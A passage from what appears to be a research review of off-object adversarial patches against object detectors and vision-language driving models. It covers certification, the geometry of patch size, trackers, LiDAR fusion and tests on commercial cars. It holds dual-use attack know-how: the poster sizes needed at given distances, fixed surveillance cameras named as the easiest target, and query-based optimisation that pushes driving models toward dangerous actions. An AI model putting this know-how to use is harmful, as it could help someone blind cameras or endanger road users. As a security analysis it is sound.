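In the newer work with guarantees, "certified detection" usually means detecting the attack, not the object. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) separates this from certified recovery, which guarantees the correct label despite the patch. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to images that the model misclassifies even without a patch. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the number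 of masks needed to cover every possible patch position, but leaves patches of unknown size to future work. ObjectSeeker already handles such patches.

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) comes closest to detection. It certifies classifiers that list every class in an image, so it could guarantee that "person" stays on the list, but it would not locate the person. ObjectSeeker still appears to be the most recent method that gives guarantees about individual boxes, and both *SpaNN* and *DisPatch* use it as their certified comparison.

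## How much does this change the practical threat?

An off-object patch can hide people and vehicles that the attacker never goes near, and it keeps working after the attacker has left. The attack works best against a fixed surveillance camera, because the patch fills the same pixels in every frame.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, show that one patch can affect the detection of many objects. They attacked detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding surfaces. Their data came from a car stopped at a traffic light. They optimised a patch on the road ahead using 245 frames and tested it on the next 245, while traffic and pedestrians moved around the car. On the detector BEVFusion-PKU, mean average precision fell from 82.4% to 35.3%, and average precision for pedestrians fell from 99.0% to 24.2%. They optimised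 the patch to push the scores of all detected objects towards zero, so false detections probably explain little of the fall.

An attacker can also avoid touching an object by projecting a pattern onto it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) describes this for parked vehicles and road signs. Unlike a poster, which only has to stay up, a projector needs a clear line to each object and a suitable surface to project onto.

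### How large the patch has to be

An off-object patch must fill some minimum share of the image, so its real size grows with its distance from the camera. A patch on a person shrinks together with the person. If a camera has a horizontal viewing angle $\theta$, a flat patch of width $W$ that faces it from distance $d$ takes up this share of the image's width:

$$\text{share}=\frac{W}{2d\tan(\theta/2)}$$

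Saha and colleagues' patch was 100 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image, or 24% of the width. A 60-degree lens covers a scene about 11.5 m wide at 10 m, so the printed patch would have to be 2.8 m wide. The table gives the width of a square patch for this and two smaller shares of a square image.

| Distance from camera | Width of scene | 24% of the width | 1% of the area | 0.64% of the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
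| 3 m | 3.5 m | 0.8 m | 0.35 m | 0.3 m |
| 10 m | 11.5 m | 2.8 m | 1.2 m | 0.9 m |
| 20 m | 23.1 m | 5.5 m | 2.3 m | 1.8 m |
| 30 m | 34.6 m | 8.3 m | 3.5 m | 2.8 m |

The last column matches the largest patch that Lovisotto and colleagues used against DETR. Those patches worked on one photograph each, so a poster would probably have to be larger.

A surveillance camera in a corridor is the easiest target. An A0 poster, 84 cm wide, fills 24% of the image width when it is 3 m from the camera, and it stays that size until someone moves the camera or takes the poster down.

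A patch on a vehicle ahead is harder to use. The whole back of a 2.5 m wide lorry fills 24% of the image width only within about 9 m, which is a normal gap in a traffic jam. At 50 km/h, a driver who leaves a two-second gap is 28 m behind, and the lorry fills less than 8%.

A billboard is even worse for the attacker. Suppose it is 6 m wide and faces the traffic, with its near edge 5 m to the side of the camera's path. It reaches 24% of the image width when the car is 21.6 m away, but its far edge leaves the frame at 19 m. At 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in less than a fifth of a second. After that, the camera sees a larger but incomplete pattern, and from about 9 m it sees none of it. A narrower lens would let the attacker use a smaller billboard, but the billboard would also leave the frame sooner.

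Patches on the road stay in front of the car longer, but the camera sees them at a shallow angle. Cheng and colleagues' patch measured 2 × 2.5 m and lay 7 m from the car. With the 1.5 m camera height and 70-degree lens they report, it would fill only about 2% of a widescreen image.

They also moved a larger patch, 3 × 5 m, away from the car. It cut mAP by 59% at 9 m, 9% at 9.5 m and 0.3% at 10 m. They suggest that the patch covered too few pixels at the longer distances. But by the same geometry, the large patch at 10 m fills about 2% of the image, as much as the smaller patch that worked at 7 m, so the patch's place in the image or its distance from the objects must matter too.

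The effect on vehicles was erratic. AP for cars, trucks, buses and trailers fell by 84% with the patch at 8 m and by 3% with it at 8.5 m, and an attacker can't choose where a car stops to within half a metre. AP for pedestrians fell more consistently, by between 48% and 76% at every distance up to 9 m.

### What the attacker has to know

Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole detection network and has recorded camera and LiDAR data at the place of the attack. Manufacturers don't publish their networks, so a practical patch would probably have to transfer from one network to another. *DPatch* reported such transfer in 2018, but with pixel values that no printer can produce.

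Two simulation studies from 2026 suggest that an attacker may need less. Both test attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models, which describe the scene in words and recommend an action. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), the patch is a 1 m² panel on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing, or a 2 × 1 m panel on a motorway billboard. Neither touches the pedestrian or the crash barrier that the model should react to.

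The researchers used no gradients. They made random changes to the patch, asked the model what the driver should do, and kept moving in the directions that brought its answer closer to "accelerate" or "turn right". This took about 6,000 queries per patch. The three models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, against a baseline of 3.8% to 6.3%.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested each patch on the other models. The patches were 73% to 91% as successful there as on the model they were made for. They transferred most easily between the two models with similar image encoders.

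These are the most direct results on roadside patches and driving decisions, but both studies come from one research group and use the same two simulated scenes. The optimisation shifted the patch by at most 5 pixels and changed its brightness by at most 10%, a much narrower range than Lee and Kolter used. The success rate also counts bad advice, which a model can give while still reporting the pedestrian.

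The billboard panel may also look too small from a distance for its optimised pattern to explain the attack's success. Dolphins, one of the models, works on images of 336 × 336 pixels. If it shrinks the whole frame to that size, a 2 m panel seen from 80 m is only 4 to 7 pixels wide, depending on the lens, and can carry little detail. Yet the attack on Dolphins succeeded in 79% of the motorway frames, counted from when the panel came into view at about that distance. Putting an ordinary advertisement on the same panel would show how much the optimisation contributed.

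### From a missed box to a missed object

A driving system's tracker links detections over time and keeps following an object for a while after its box disappears, so the system doesn't lose a pedestrian when the detector misses them in one frame. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker that drops an object after 60 frames, or two seconds of video, without a detection. An attacker who only suppresses detections has to succeed in all 60 frames. If a patch hid an object in 90% of frames and the failures were independent, it would hide it for 60 frames in a row about 0.2% of the time.

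Real detection failures are not independent from frame to frame, especially when the camera is fixed and the scene barely changes. A person who enters the frame already hidden never gets a track. A moving car is harder for the attacker, because the size and angle of the patch change with every frame.

Attacking the tracker is easier. In the same 2019 study, fooling the detector in only two or three consecutive frames was enough to mislead the tracker's prediction of where an object was going. The attacker must control where a false box appears, which is a different skill from hiding an object.

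*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) measured how attacks on stop-sign detection affect a car's driving. The researchers printed stop signs with patches and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m. They fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. The best attack hid the sign in 71% of frames, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

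The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop. With one of the patches, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker registered it in time to stop. When the researchers redesigned the attack around the car's braking and the sizes at which the sign actually appears in the image, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. Because fooling a detector does not necessarily change how the vehicle behaves, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also calls for tests on hardware in which the car reacts to what it sees.

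### Tests on cars that people can buy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from best-selling brands at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They put patches from three published attacks on stop signs and speed limit signs. Each attack came in two versions, made on different public detectors, and they tested 30 combinations of sign, patch and car. Two succeeded, both on the stop sign and against the same car, and each worked in all three attempts. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred between research models.

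Three of the four cars had a memory that makes signs hard to hide. If the car saw a sign for one second, and the researchers then covered it for a minute, the car still reacted as it drove past the sign's position. A hiding attack therefore has to work along the whole approach. If $f_j$ is the chance of hiding the sign during stretch $j$ of the road, the chance of hiding it from the driver is roughly

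$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j$$

where each stretch is long enough for the car to memorise the sign. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time in each of five stretches succeeds overall only 33% of the time. One patch hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, even with full knowledge of the detector, but scored 6.6% on this measure.

Memory doesn't explain all the failed attacks. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the only car the patches fooled had memory. The cars' own detectors must differ considerably from the public ones.

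All of these patches were on the signs. The earlier tests on commercial cars that Wang and colleagues list either put stickers on signs or replaced the signs with posters, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) altered the signs too. None of these tests directly showed how a commercial car would react to a poster beside the road. Memory should make hiding a sign with such a poster harder, though. The billboard in the earlier calculation reaches full strength for a fraction of a second, and the car may have memorised the sign long before that. A car can't memorise a moving pedestrian in the same way, so it would have only the tracker's short grace period.

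### Cameras and LiDAR together

Many driverless cars also carry LiDAR, which should help because a printed pattern doesn't change an object's shape. Cheng and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how the network combines LiDAR and camera data. They tested six models that used both sensors and one that used only cameras. The road patch lowered mAP by 57% on one model and 38% on another, and changed it by less than 1.5% on the other five.

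Both vulnerable models processed images with a Swin Transformer, which uses attention. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one of them with a convolutional ResNet instead, the regions where an attack would do most damage shrank towards the objects. This agrees with the comparisons of networks that gather more or less context, and it means an engineer could reduce the risk from road patches by changing one component.

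On the standard benchmark, BEVFusion-PKU scores 64.9% with LiDAR alone and 67.9% with both sensors, so the camera adds only 3 points in normal use. Under attack, the fused detector lost 47 points on the traffic-light recording. The two tests use different data, but they suggest that a fused detector can do worse under attack than one that uses only LiDAR. Some systems run a separate detector for each sensor and compare the results afterwards. A patch would then corrupt only one of the two results, and the outcome would depend on which one the system favors.

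Extra cameras help only if they capture the same object without the patch in view. The cars in this dataset have six cameras that face different ways, so a pedestrian ahead appears mainly in the front image. If a network merges the views, errors caused by the patch in one view may also spread to the others, as they did in Alam and colleagues' seven-camera test.

Cheng and colleagues also printed their road patch. They used a phone to photograph three volunteers on a closed road, then replaced the front camera's images with these photographs and kept the original LiDAR data. The volunteers' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217, below the researchers' detection threshold of 0.3. This is good evidence that the pattern survives printing, but no car drove towards the patch, so the test doesn't show whether a vehicle would have hit anyone.

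In a complete car, the driver and the emergency systems can also react. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated both in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* and found that timely intervention matters for preventing accidents, and that safety mechanisms can conflict with one another.

### Where recent attacks put the patch

Researchers who build new attacks on driving and pedestrian detection still mostly put the patch on the target. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the method pastes the patch at the centre of each detected object, scaled to the object's size, and the simulated tests put it on truck panels. The paper does, however, introduce the attack with a picture of a patch "strategically placed in the environment". Yan, Hu and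 colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, attach theirs to the pedestrian's body. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), simulated pedestrians wear the patches on T-shirts.

Putting the patch on the object makes it easier to transfer the attack between detectors. Zhu and colleagues optimised their patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on SSD, which they had not used in optimisation. SSD's mAP on COCO was 32.1% with the patch and 56.9% with a plain grey square in the same place. An on-object patch is also always in view when its target is, and it can be small. Cao and colleagues made a detector miss a pedestrian with a single A4 patch on the chest, while a blank sheet left the detector's confidence above 0.9. Someone trying to avoid detection therefore has little reason to put up a separate poster several metres wide.

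But these papers don't compare the two placements, so they don't show that off-object patches fail. The papers by Zhu and Yan also share three authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the whole field than two independent choices would be.

The black-box attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* can put a patch anywhere in the image. Its search covers a grid of positions but favours those near or overlapping an object. It hid the most confidently detected class in 77.5% of images on YOLOv5, with a patch covering a median of 8.3% of the image. The paper gives no separate results for patches that did not touch the object. Without the preference for objects, the success rate was 78.9%. That could mean position matters little, or that a patch so large often touches the main object wherever it goes. The attack also makes a new patch for every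 image, and the printed test was of a patch on a bottle, photographed from 40 to 54 cm away.

### A wider threat or a laboratory result?

Tests of worn patches don't cover an attacker who wants a machine to overlook other people. Off-object patches therefore matter more for sabotage than for evading surveillance, where a worn A4 sheet may be enough. Guarding the objects would not stop a saboteur, and existing guarantees against distant patches cover only some objects. On this view, there are few successful road tests because few people have tried.

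The case against a large change in the threat is that many conditions must hold at once. The patch must be large, stay in the frame, survive printing, and work on an unknown network for long enough to outlast the tracker. Each experiment meets some of these conditions and assumes the rest. Even strips laid around parked cars, which are much easier to place, became less effective when filmed. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, surveyed 94 physical attacks and noted that most research still concentrates on digital ones. They write that attacks "have manifested in real-world scenarios", but their example is a printed image that fooled a classifier in an experiment. The studies discussed here are also experiments, so they can't show whether anyone has used such a patch with hostile intent.

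For moving cars, the evidence favours the sceptical view. The patch is large enough only briefly, if at all, and the car has memory, a tracker and often LiDAR. Most of these obstacles disappear with a fixed indoor camera. There is often no second sensor, the attacker can photograph the scene from near the camera, and an A0 poster is big enough. It is still unclear whether a printed poster can hide whole people at the far side of the room from a network the attacker has never seen. Lee and Kolter's webcam demonstration is the closest test so far, but they knew the network, and their patch worked poorly on distant objects.
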